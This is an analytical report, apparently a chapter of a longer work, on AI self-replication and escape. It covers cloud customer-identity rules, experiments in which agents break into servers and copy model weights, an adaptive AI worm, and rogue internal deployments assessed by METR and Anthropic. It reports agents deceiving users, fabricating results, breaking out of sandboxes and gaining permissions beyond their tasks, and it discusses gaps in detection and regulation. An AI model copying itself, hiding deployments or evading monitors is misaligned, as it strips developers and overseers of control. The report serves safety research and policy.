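A provider usually starts by asking a new customer for a name and contact details, and may ask for documents or company records before a large contract. These checks establish who is responsible for the account, but not which program will use it.

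Paying a provider also involves a bank or card company, which has checked its own customers. A provider that accepts a fraudulent payment may have to bear the loss, so it has reason to examine unfamiliar accounts closely.

Most large providers also limit what new accounts can rent. The starting allowance for powerful accelerators is often small or zero, and customers have to request more. These limits exist mainly to manage capacity and prevent fraud, but they also restrict how quickly copies could multiply in a new account. A copy that needs 16 accelerators faces a higher barrier than one that fits on a single accelerator, because the customer has to explain the larger request or at least wait for an answer.

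Once a rented server starts sending spam or attacking a website, the victim can trace the traffic to the provider and report it, and the provider can then investigate or ask the customer for an explanation. Such reports work well against conspicuous misconduct, but a copy that did ordinary paid work would give nobody a reason to complain. From outside, its inference would look much like any company's. Providers generally don't inspect what their customers' programs are doing, partly because businesses would not trust them with confidential data if they did.

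The last check is suspension. A provider can cut off an account for fraud, unpaid bills or breaking the terms of service, but only after one of the other checks has flagged a problem. Suspension ends only that rental and does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

Together, these checks make it hard to rent many machines at short notice without human involvement. They are weaker against a small copy whose account belongs to a real, paying customer. Most are business practices that providers can change as they like unless the law sets a minimum.

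### The American identification rule that stalled

The United States came close to requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce proposed this in January 2024 in its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) ("KYC" stands for "know your customer"). When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it pointed out that other industries already had similar requirements. The official aim was to keep foreign hackers from using American cloud services.

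Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the internet addresses from which the customer used the service. Providers could have verified identities with documents, other methods or both, as long as they reasonably believed they knew who the customer was. If they couldn't verify a customer's identity, they would have needed procedures for when to refuse an account, restrict it or monitor it more closely, and close it. They would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The requirements would also have covered free trials, and foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have had to run similar programmes.

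The proposal had gaps that matter for escape. It exempted accounts whose customers and owners were all "U.S. persons", a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, so it would not have covered an American who rented a server for an agent. It defined a customer as a natural person or an organisation. A provider also had to identify a company's "beneficial owners", the individuals who substantially control it or own at least a quarter of it. If a company carried out an AI system's instructions, the proposal would not have required the provider to identify the system.

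A separate part of the proposal dealt with reports on training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Its definitions also included models that could evade human control through deception. But the reports concerned training, and running a copied model requires only inference.

The proposal appears never to have become binding. A March 2025 copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, is labeled "proposed, but not yet enacted". The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on identifying cloud customers and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the national emergency on which the 2021 order depends and still listed that order among the measures taken under it. The legal basis for identifying customers therefore seems to have survived, but the basis for the training reports is gone.

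Later events also suggest that the 2024 proposal is not in force. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). In December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call for the government to make providers screen customers who use their machines to develop AI and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

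Smith argues that these checks would add a layer of protection, particularly for open-weight models. The argument has some force, because the company renting out the hardware may be the only business in contact with somebody who runs a downloaded model. Microsoft is one of the largest such companies, and a legal duty would also bind its competitors. Its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask which checks would be worth their cost, especially for small providers. Both the bill and Smith's proposal are mainly about China's access to American computing power, so any effect on escaped copies would be a by-product if either became law.

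### The remote-access rule of November 2026

American export law had long treated renting out a chip differently from selling it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the distinction to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security held that providing computing power through the cloud was outside the export rules. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. A company that could not lawfully receive advanced chips could therefore use the same chips in another country's data centre.

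The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Since 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such companies after receiving its chips may also need a licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see in online shops and on social media.

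The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who their customers are and, above all, who owns them, directly or indirectly. "Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look. But the investigation concerns corporate nationality. The rule doesn't require a data centre to find out which model a customer runs, whether the customer obtained the weights lawfully, or whether a person or an agent is giving the instructions.

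The rule's threshold is also far above what an escaped copy would need. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that work as one. The unit combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Over 40 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each running on 16 H100s, would fit below it. The threshold suits the rule's purpose, which is to stop foreign companies from training advanced models, but it means the rule offers little protection against small, unauthorised deployments, even in the countries it targets.

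The November rule also formally removed most of a January 2025 rule, including an export-control category for the weights of some AI models. The government had never enforced that category.

### Europe and China

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its NIS2 directive requires a cloud provider to verify the identity of everyone who rents an accelerator. The AI Act places its duties mainly on those who develop, supply or use AI systems. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, requires cloud providers to manage risks to their own systems and report serious incidents. A European provider may still check its customers to prevent fraud or comply with sanctions.

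China's Cybersecurity Law has since 2017 required companies that provide internet access, domain names and some other online services to obtain their users' real identities. The large Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names before using servers in mainland China. This makes anonymous rental harder than it would be under American or European law, and gives the authorities someone to question if a server causes problems. But registration identifies only the person or company responsible for the server, not the programs they allow to run on it.

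## How far have models got in tests of copying themselves?

To turn weights and a suitable machine into a working copy, a person or program must get access to the machine, move the weights, a very large file, onto it, install the software that runs the model, start the model with its harness, and check that it answers. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much of this agents can do alone. Agents now pass tests they couldn't pass two years ago. In every test, though, the researchers did part of the work beforehand, and what the result shows depends on which part.

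### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

In the simplest test, the agent has access to a second machine and instructions to set up a copy of itself there. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai, which first demonstrated such copying in 2024, later tried this with 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. It chose mainly open-weight models, because an agent built on a closed model could copy only its harness.

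Pan and colleagues gave each agent ten attempts. They told it to replicate itself but not how, and the second machine had only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing. They counted an attempt as a success if a separate model and harness were running at the end and both responded to messages. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this.

The success rate rose with model size, from 10% (1 of 10 attempts) at 14 billion parameters to 70% (7 of 10) at 123 billion. With so few attempts, the exact rates are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 2% to 40% and from 40% to 89%. The pattern across the models is stronger evidence. No model that scored 39 or less on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, copied itself in any attempt.

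These results contrasted with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own assessments. Between April 2024 and February 2025, the two companies had tested models that ranked higher on many public scoreboards, and had concluded that these could complete only a few of the key sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests, and point out that a model may fail in one setup and succeed in a slightly different one. The Fudan task was also relatively easy, because the agents already had a machine to copy themselves to, a virtual one simulated in software on a physical server that the researchers controlled.

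Pan and colleagues made the task harder in some runs, with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space, and some of these runs still succeeded. Some agents shut down other programs that were in their way, which would probably attract attention on a machine that somebody else was using.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-replication separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, extracting weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it there for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families.

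That score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which makes it more generous than it sounds. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A success rate of only 7% per attempt gives a score of 52% when one success in ten attempts is enough. The 52% is the relevant figure if failed attempts have no consequences, but the 7% matters more if the first failure sets off an alarm.

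Scores on separate tasks also don't show whether one agent can do everything in order. By 2025 the institute's measure of replication ability had reached 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of success in each of RepliBench's four areas would get through all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴), again assuming that success in one area doesn't affect the odds in the others. Finding the real figure required running the whole sequence.

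### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous abilities in AI systems, did this in May 2026 and added a step that the Fudan test had left out. Their agents started with no access to the target machine, so each had to find a weakness in it, take control, move the weights across and start a working copy, all without human help. The researchers still made the task easier by building the targets themselves, giving each a single simple weakness, installing no defences, and telling the agent which machine to attack.

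The group ran more than 1,000 experiments. These are the results for the first target:

| Model doing the work | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72% of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
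| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 0% of 85 | 0% of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, nine months later. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in all 35, and produced 29 working copies. Almost all of the improvement came from transferring a huge file and getting unfamiliar software to run, rather than from better hacking.

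The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than themselves, because nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI has their weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs another model. That rate would not carry over to the next generation of copies, because the new copy would be a Qwen agent, and Qwen agents succeeded in 19% of their runs against the same target.

The Qwen agents did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one accelerator, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Air and colleagues note that this matches GPT-5.4's rate, but the two models had somewhat different tasks. GPT-5.4 worked alone and installed another model's weights, whereas the Qwen runs split the work between two agents. The samples are also small, so the true rate for either model could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

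Two Qwen models with the same number of parameters make a better comparison. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, produced four in 31. A newer model of the same size can therefore do noticeably better on the same hardware.

Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to transfers that ran out of time or agents that ran out of memory for the record of their work, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is doubtful, because an agent that loses track of a long job has reached a limit of some kind, even if it understood every step. But developers are working hard on both problems for commercial reasons, so these failures are unlikely to last.

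### How success rates multiply

Replication can continue only if the copies can make further copies, so Air and colleagues tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B could attack new targets, each with a different weakness. They call each step a hop. Excluding refusals, 19% of runs succeeded at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

The targets differed from hop to hop, and some were harder for the agents than others, so the decline doesn't mean that copying degrades the model. The copies have the same weights as the original and mostly kept its ability to attack.

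If each agent gets one attempt, the chance of completing a chain is the product of the chances at each hop:

P(three hops) = 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

Only about one chain in a thousand would reach the third target. The share is even lower if refusals count as failures, because a copy that refuses to continue also ends the chain. The formula for repeated attempts gives a very different result if every agent can try up to ten times.

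| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, refusals left out | 19% | 9% | 6% | 0.1% |
| One attempt, refusals counted as failures | 7% | 9% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| Up to ten attempts, refusals left out | 88% | 61% | 46% | 25% |

The last row is an illustration, and it is optimistic for the agent. It assumes that nobody reacts to the first nine failures and that attempts are independent, but a model that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason. Even so, the gap between 0.1% and 25% explains why people can look at the same test and disagree about whether self-replication works. They partly disagree about how many attempts an agent would get.

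Chains of copies would still break at higher success rates, though less often. At 81% per hop, 53% of chains would survive three hops and 12% would survive ten. In practice, one copy might also produce several others, so a single broken chain would matter less. Whether the number of copies grew would depend on how fast people removed them.

In most of these tests, the researchers saved each successful copy and restarted it themselves for the next hop. They also ran a stricter version in which the agent had to launch its successor. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in two of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in one of 16.

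In the most striking demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on the first of four rented servers, which were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The model broke into the second server and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third server, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Nobody intervened after the start, and the three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

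This showed that real servers run by different companies were no obstacle in themselves, which the tests on simulated machines had left open. It was only one completed chain, so it gives no success rate. If Qwen3.6-27B's 33% from the first target applied at every hop, about one attempt in 27 would get that far. The researchers had also prepared the route by setting up every server so that the agent could find the next target under the same name.

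### A worm that found its own targets

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods for breaking in, so patching the flaws it relies on stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026; led by the University of Toronto) described a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a separate approach for each machine it encountered.

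The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices. The team had given these machines weaknesses that are common in real companies, but did not tell the worm which machines had which. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself onto 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

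The paper also puts the exploited share of the network at 73.8%. That figure appears to be the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. Dividing by all 33 machines instead gives 70%.

Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, breaks the results down by stage. The worm succeeded about 80% of the time at finding a weakness, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at copying itself afterwards, or about 37% for all three stages combined. If these are rates per attempt, the worm could still reach 62% of the machines by trying repeatedly. Guan and colleagues report that when an attempt on a machine failed, other copies of the worm tried again. Unreliable agents with a week to spend and no penalty for failure therefore got much further than their success rate suggests, which is a real case of the effect in the last row of the table above.

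The figure of 20.4 machines is larger than the number of copies of the model, because many devices can't run one. When the worm reached a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. On a weaker machine it installed only the harness, which sent its requests to one of the GPU machines. A machine with only the harness does not hold a complete replica, and the worm on it would stop working if every GPU machine went offline. Guan and colleagues are right that no single machine was essential, but the number of GPU machines is a better measure of how many would have to be taken offline to stop the worm.

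Guan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. Earlier evaluators had considered models of that size too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues argue that these models could already make adequate decisions but lacked specialised knowledge, and that a good harness can supply much of that knowledge. They built an elaborate harness and have withheld important parts of its design.

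The harness complicates any comparison with the Palisade study, which used general-purpose harnesses without tuning them for the task. The Toronto worm had purpose-built tools for copying itself, so its 88% at that stage reflects the researchers' engineering as well as the model's skill. These tools make the test more realistic for judging what a determined person could release, but less informative about an agent that starts with only its ordinary work tools.

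The worm also broke into machines using three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. It read the published notices during the run. Its attacks were therefore not limited to weaknesses covered in the model's training data, and owners who delay installing security updates would be at greater risk from such a worm than from ordinary ones.

### Small models on cheap devices

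The Palisade and Toronto agents both depended on machines with powerful GPUs, which are scarce outside data centres. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether small models could copy themselves without such hardware. The work, done at Anthropic, consists of several experiments, which press coverage tended to treat as one.

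In one experiment, researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them because no single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a task of 100,000 tokens would take about three days, against 33 minutes in a data centre at 50 tokens a second. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), attributes the low speed to the boxes working one after another, so that each has to wait for the others. People, not an agent, set up the boxes. The experiment shows that such devices can run a useful model, which was not obvious, though very slowly.

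Another experiment tested whether a small model could adapt to unfamiliar machines. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, had to get a second model running on nine types of hardware, including machines with Nvidia and AMD chips, Windows computers and Macs. It succeeded on eight. This matters because an ordinary worm fails on a device that its author didn't plan for.

The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud computers behind a firewall, set up to behave like Android devices. An agent started on one and had to find the others, copy itself over and get a model running on each. Among the open-weight models Anthropic tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that 39 of 40 installations worked. Smaller models could do individual steps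 but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

This result is limited in two ways. The researchers had removed the login that would normally protect the devices, so breaking in required no skill, and Saxton notes that they describe the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 also installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, rather than itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes over the full sequence, so there is little reason to think that the Llama copies could have continued by themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

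The study also tested whether copies could learn from one another. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The calculation that multiplied success rates along a chain of hops used rates that stayed fixed or fell. Because the rates rose here, a calculation based on the first generation could underestimate how far a chain would get. But the figure covers only one stage, and 84% is the best result rather than the average.

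Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think small models that replicate with their own weights might be possible soon after that. Matching GLM-5.2 by then is plausible, given the jump that Air and colleagues saw between two Qwen models of the same size, but replication soon afterwards is much less certain. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on devices without a login would still have to break into devices that require one, and an agent running on TV boxes could reason only as fast as that hardware allows.

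*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. To gauge how much computing power such devices have, the researchers looked at Kimwolf, a criminal network of more than two million infected devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. Together, the devices have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, which in a data centre could run two copies of a trillion-parameter model on 16 chips each.

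Saxton informally tried one of the smallest models, with a billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home. Given a list of three devices, the model correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening with one model is weak evidence, and Anthropic's forecast concerns models 8 to 30 times larger. Still, the mistake is typical, and when self-copying takes dozens of commands, a single invented device or file can end the attempt.

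By early December the forecast had a few weeks left to run. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a November paper, doesn't settle it, despite the title. In it, a model writes the training material for its offspring and the code that defines and trains them, instead of copying a file of weights. The first experiments used models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch in every generation. The paper is about evolution, and offspring trained from a description can differ from their parents, which gives selection the variation it needs and that identical copies lack.

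### Were the tests too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. In remarks that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

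Kurtzer describes the experiment accurately, and Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the same facts. Given those facts, the result does not show that small models can spread through people's homes. The facts weaken the forecast less, because it depends on how quickly small models are improving. Someone who rejects the forecast would need to argue that the improvement will slow down, or that the steps missing from the test are much harder than the steps it included.

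The missing steps are probably harder. Air and colleagues concede that real servers seldom keep the login details an attacker needs in such convenient places, and that their targets lacked the layers of defence that companies install. They reply that other studies show models getting better at breaking in, and that their own contribution concerns what happens afterwards. Their figures support the second point, since Opus 4.6 turned 83% of its successful break-ins into working copies. But on well-defended servers, the overall success rate could depend mostly on the break-in. If Opus 4.6 could break into only 5% of them, for example, that rate would fall from 81% to about 4%.

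Finding servers to break into may be harder still. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable over the internet and are weak enough for current open-weight models to enter, though they did not test this. The Toronto worm searched for its own targets, which partly answers the objection, but it did so in a network of 33 machines where the researchers had provided both the GPUs and the weaknesses. Machines with both are a small fraction of those on the open internet.

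The objection about explicit instructions matters for a system acting on its own initiative, but not for a person who deliberately releases an agent, because that person can give the instructions. Refusals offer limited protection against such a person. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second hop and 78% at the third, and Air and colleagues found that its refusals depended heavily on how they worded the task. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

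In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins said that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network", and that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly do it currently because of the resources it needs. Other experts in the article said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

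The arithmetic supports them for the larger models. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for each replication. Even if the transfer took the full hour, it would average over 260 megabits a second. Afterwards the new copy would keep an expensive GPU busy. Air and colleagues agree that all this is visible in principle, but reply that companies working with AI move large models and start inference servers every day, and that successive copies did not look alike, which makes it harder to write a rule to detect them.

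Each side's description fits some real networks. A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out at an accountancy firm but might pass unnoticed at an AI company. The accountancy firm is unlikely to own a suitable GPU, though, so the networks that could run a large copy are often those where it would be least noticeable.

Small models are harder to detect when they are copied. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. A transfer of that size is easier to notice between household devices, because a TV box has no ordinary reason to send another TV box 4 gigabytes. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's researchers think internet providers could detect such transfers and quarantine the customers involved.

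In their last reply, Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the 10 days that a company typically takes to detect an intruder, a median from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Ten days would allow at least 240 hops if every one succeeded. But that median includes patient attackers who take little and avoid notice, whereas an agent that moves 119 gigabytes and occupies a GPU is conspicuous, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. On the other hand, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so their results can't show how a stealthier one would do. Neither team has published a test of a replicating agent against people whose job is to catch it.

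## Could unauthorised copies run inside the developer's own data centres?

A copy that stayed inside its developer's data centres would avoid most of the obstacles to leaving, because it would not have to get past limits on outbound traffic, satisfy a cloud provider or break into anyone's server. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents don't need a new copy of the weights, because an unapproved harness can run them by sending requests to the inference service that the company's staff already use.

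### Fewer conditions, but no independence

| What the agents need | Outside the developer | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file has to leave the company's network | The company's machines already hold it |
| Accelerators | Somebody has to rent, take over or lend them | Thousands are already running |
| Money | Somebody has to cover the rent or the electricity | The developer pays the bills |
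| Permissions | New accounts and logins | Some agents may already run programs and experiments |
| Who can stop them | A provider, a hardware owner or a helper | The developer, once it knows where to look |

Agents inside AI companies already have considerable access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described wide internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and safeguards, with and without a human operator. In early internal use, the model had also been aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens, which let a program into other systems. Anthropic wrote that serious harm would become highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with as little supervision as senior staff, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

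A rogue deployment has none of the four kinds of independence, because the developer can switch it off and controls everything it depends on. Its agents can keep running only while nobody has noticed them or staff can't find them all.

Unauthorised copies become harder to hide as their number grows. One copy of a trillion-parameter model running on 16 accelerators would take up 0.016% of a 100,000-accelerator cluster. A thousand copies would take up 16%, and researchers waiting for machines would soon ask about the missing capacity.

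### METR's assessment of four companies

METR published its report in May 2026, after a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

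Most earlier outside evaluations had tested one model shortly before its release. METR assessed whole companies, in a way it designed to repeat periodically. This suits the problem better because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it.

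METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to capability, propensity and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, explains that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The conclusion that agents could plausibly have started a rogue deployment does not mean that METR found one at any of the four companies.

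### Capability and cheating

METR judged capability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

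Agents did best when they could easily check their progress, as in finding software flaws or making a program faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. This difference largely explains METR's split conclusion. Starting extra agents is ordinary engineering work, but keeping them running while skilled staff hunt for them requires the skills the agents lacked.

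But Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when testers explicitly told it to. The company called this concerning but did not think it undermined its other conclusions.

Most of the evidence on motive comes from cases of cheating. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of restricted environments or gained extra permissions, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. METR collected these known cases from published documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so they can't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work.

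METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. However, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure how prone agents are to misbehave.

The motive that METR considered plausible may therefore be mundane. An agent might start unauthorised helpers to help it finish a difficult job, with no aim of keeping them running afterwards. Such a deployment would probably be less persistent than one with a long-running objective of its own. But it would still be unauthorised, and an agent that covers its tracks to hide a shortcut could also hide the helpers.

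METR's most reassuring finding about opportunity was that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If an agent has to plan in readable text, software and staff have a chance to catch the plan before it succeeds. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and had gaps.

### What the companies could withhold

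The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but the companies could still influence the report. Any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective.

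METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It says that this affected which redactions it challenged, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so the public conclusion applies to the four companies as a group, and readers can't tell whether one was much more exposed than the rest. METR stands by its findings, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

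The findings are also becoming dated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of early December, almost nine months after the assessment period ended, METR does not appear to have published a second assessment. The most detailed later evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of itself.

### Anthropic's risk reports

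Anthropic's public risk ratings have become less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report also rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low". In August, according to Axios, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

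Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the company's models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. It lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" separately from self-exfiltration. Other routes include sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of future models, so agents could do lasting damage without leaving the company.

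Anthropic divides misalignment into several types, such as the known kinds and possible unknown ones, and estimates the risk from each as a product:

risk = P(the misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of that harm left after safeguards

The argument for low values relies heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and restrain them. The absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing serious is wrong if this claim is true, but otherwise a model that behaves well under observation could be hiding something, and several of the other claims fail too. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

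Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts at harm the company could reverse, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each of 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. The chance is lower if the attempts are alike.

This argument is less reassuring about irreversible harm, where one success may be enough. Anthropic expects such harm to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a persistent rogue deployment. The company can switch off the machines running a rogue deployment, but that would not undo what the agents had already done, such as sending out a copy of the weights. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and contain self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment before either caused a catastrophe.

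In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi partly accepts this. A persistent deployment that met Anthropic's demanding definition would probably be large enough to detect. But that doesn't rule out the small deployments that METR thought plausible. Zvi is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future self-exfiltration. He also doubts its confidence that it would notice trouble, because it discovered its models' break-ins during security tests only in a later review. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on the absence of warning signs, although the review also shows that Anthropic had records it could search for past incidents.

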